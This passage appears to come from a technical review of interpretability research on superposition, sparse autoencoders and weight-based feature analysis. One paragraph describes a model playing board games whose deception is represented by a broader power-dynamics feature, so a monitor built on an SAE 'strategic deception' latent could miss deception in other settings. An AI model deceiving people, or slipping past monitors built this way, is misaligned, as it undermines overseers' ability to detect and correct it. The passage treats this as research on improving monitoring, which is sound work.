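Superposition generally makes it impossible to edit one feature without affecting others. Adding a vector of length 1 to an activation changes the reading along every direction that overlaps it. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical change is 0.016 and the largest is about 0.08. By contrast, adding a vector of length 1 along u + v changes the readings of a and b by 0.71 each. Large effects on a few known features are a warning sign that a direction may be a combination of them, though stored features can also have similar directions,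 as "December" and "Christmas" did.

Negative results are ambiguous too. If a later layer computes "a and b" again from the separate features, removing w may have no effect even though the model stores w. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the removal. The circuit that Makelov and colleagues studied contains backup attention heads, which make tests that alter only one component harder to interpret.

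Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing part of an activation can have the intended effect through a different mechanism from the one the researcher has in mind. For example, a model might store a feature a in the first of two coordinates, while its output equals the second, which is normally zero. If a researcher replaces the activation's component along the diagonal (1, 1) for an input with a = 0 with the one from an input with a = 1, the activation changes from (0, 0) to (½, ½) and the output rises by ½. The output changes because the intervention activates the second coordinate, even though the model does not use the stored value of a.

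### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a careful intervention starts with a candidate direction, which may come from the wrong dictionary. The 2025 forum post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that analysing one layer's activations by themselves is likely to find features that describe statistical patterns in the activations instead of the features the model uses in its computations.

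In one of the post's examples, an activation represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because that requires one active latent per object instead of two. Sparsity can also favour separate latents. If three items from each of two lists are active at once, a dictionary with one latent per item needs six active latents, while a dictionary with one latent per pair needs nine. In both cases, sparsity determines which dictionary the SAE learns, but later layers may use the other one.

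Another example has ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction affects the output. The activations alone don't distinguish this direction, and an SAE would probably return others. One reader pointed out that gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each neuron, would reveal the direction.

Braun and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in a language model, as Shi and colleagues recount. In an ordinary SAE, 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. At tokens after the first, replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output and later activations had only two latents there. Counting the ordinary SAE's latents would have greatly exaggerated how many features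 mattered for the model's output.

Some readers thought the post's title was too strong. One suggested using interventions to check whether a candidate feature affects the output. Another argued that latents for "red square" and "red circle" are still a useful translation of "red", because a researcher can combine their effects. Someone replied that both approaches use information about later computation, as the post recommends, but agreed that the examples are not conclusive.

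The argument is stronger for whether a network uses a feature than for whether it stores one. If the average activations for the four combinations of two colours and two shapes lie at the corners of a parallelogram, the combinations have no separate direction in those averages. Researchers can find this without examining later layers. But later layers might still compute and use "red square", and the activations alone cannot show whether they do.

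### Looking for features in the weights

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* proposes that a model's features should be recognisable from its weights, without access to the full dataset. It suggests testing whether a researcher can tell five real SAE features from five invented ones with similar properties. The researcher may look at a single prompt but may not use the dataset.

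The dataset is excluded because an SAE can learn patterns that the model never learned to use. For example, if the SAE's training data included Wikipedia but the model's did not, the SAE might have a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, which the model never had a reason to store. In another example from the post, an SAE finds a direction for "strategic deception" in a model playing board games, but the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on the deception latent could miss deception in other settings.

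The proposal works in small networks with known inputs. Bal could identify the 10 dropped features because their columns in the weight matrix were nearly zero. A language model has no list of input features, so researchers have to infer what each direction means. They still need data for that, because weights can show that a model distinguishes two things without showing what those things are.

If the model stores the combination "a and b", some earlier component must write along w, such as a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and has output weights in that direction. If the model also uses the stored combination, later weights must respond to w. If the combination is only readable, nothing writes along w, but a later neuron could still compute the combination itself using input weights along u + v and an offset of −1. Finding u + v in the later weights is therefore not evidence that the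 combination was already stored.

Weights can also resolve an ambiguity in the activations. As discussed earlier, the third direction w can represent either the AND or the XOR of two features, a and b. A later neuron that responds to u, v and w with strengths 0, 0 and 1 receives the AND, while one with strengths 1, 1 and −2 receives a + b − 2ab, which is the XOR. Different neurons may read different combinations, so there may be no single answer for the whole layer.

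Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. If a neuron's input weights point exactly along one feature's direction, the neuron will still respond slightly to every overlapping feature. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 1,400 unrelated features would appear to have a connection stronger than 0.05 to such a neuron. A real but weak connection could easily be lost among them. Shi and colleagues report that Olah and colleagues (2025) found this problem in toy models. For one feature in a small language model, real connections and interference also overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

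Another approach splits the weights themselves into simple components, only a few of which are needed for each input, so feature directions don't have to be chosen first. Shi and colleagues report that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied this to a language model with about 67 million parameters. Each component reads one direction and writes another. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original 38,912, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the sparse replacement models they used for comparison, the number of live latents kept growing with dictionary size.

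A stable count is encouraging, but these components are not necessarily stored features. Several components could write to the same feature, and one component could write a mixture of features. The method also required that any combination of supposedly unimportant components could be removed without changing the output, but the researchers searched for counterexamples and found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.
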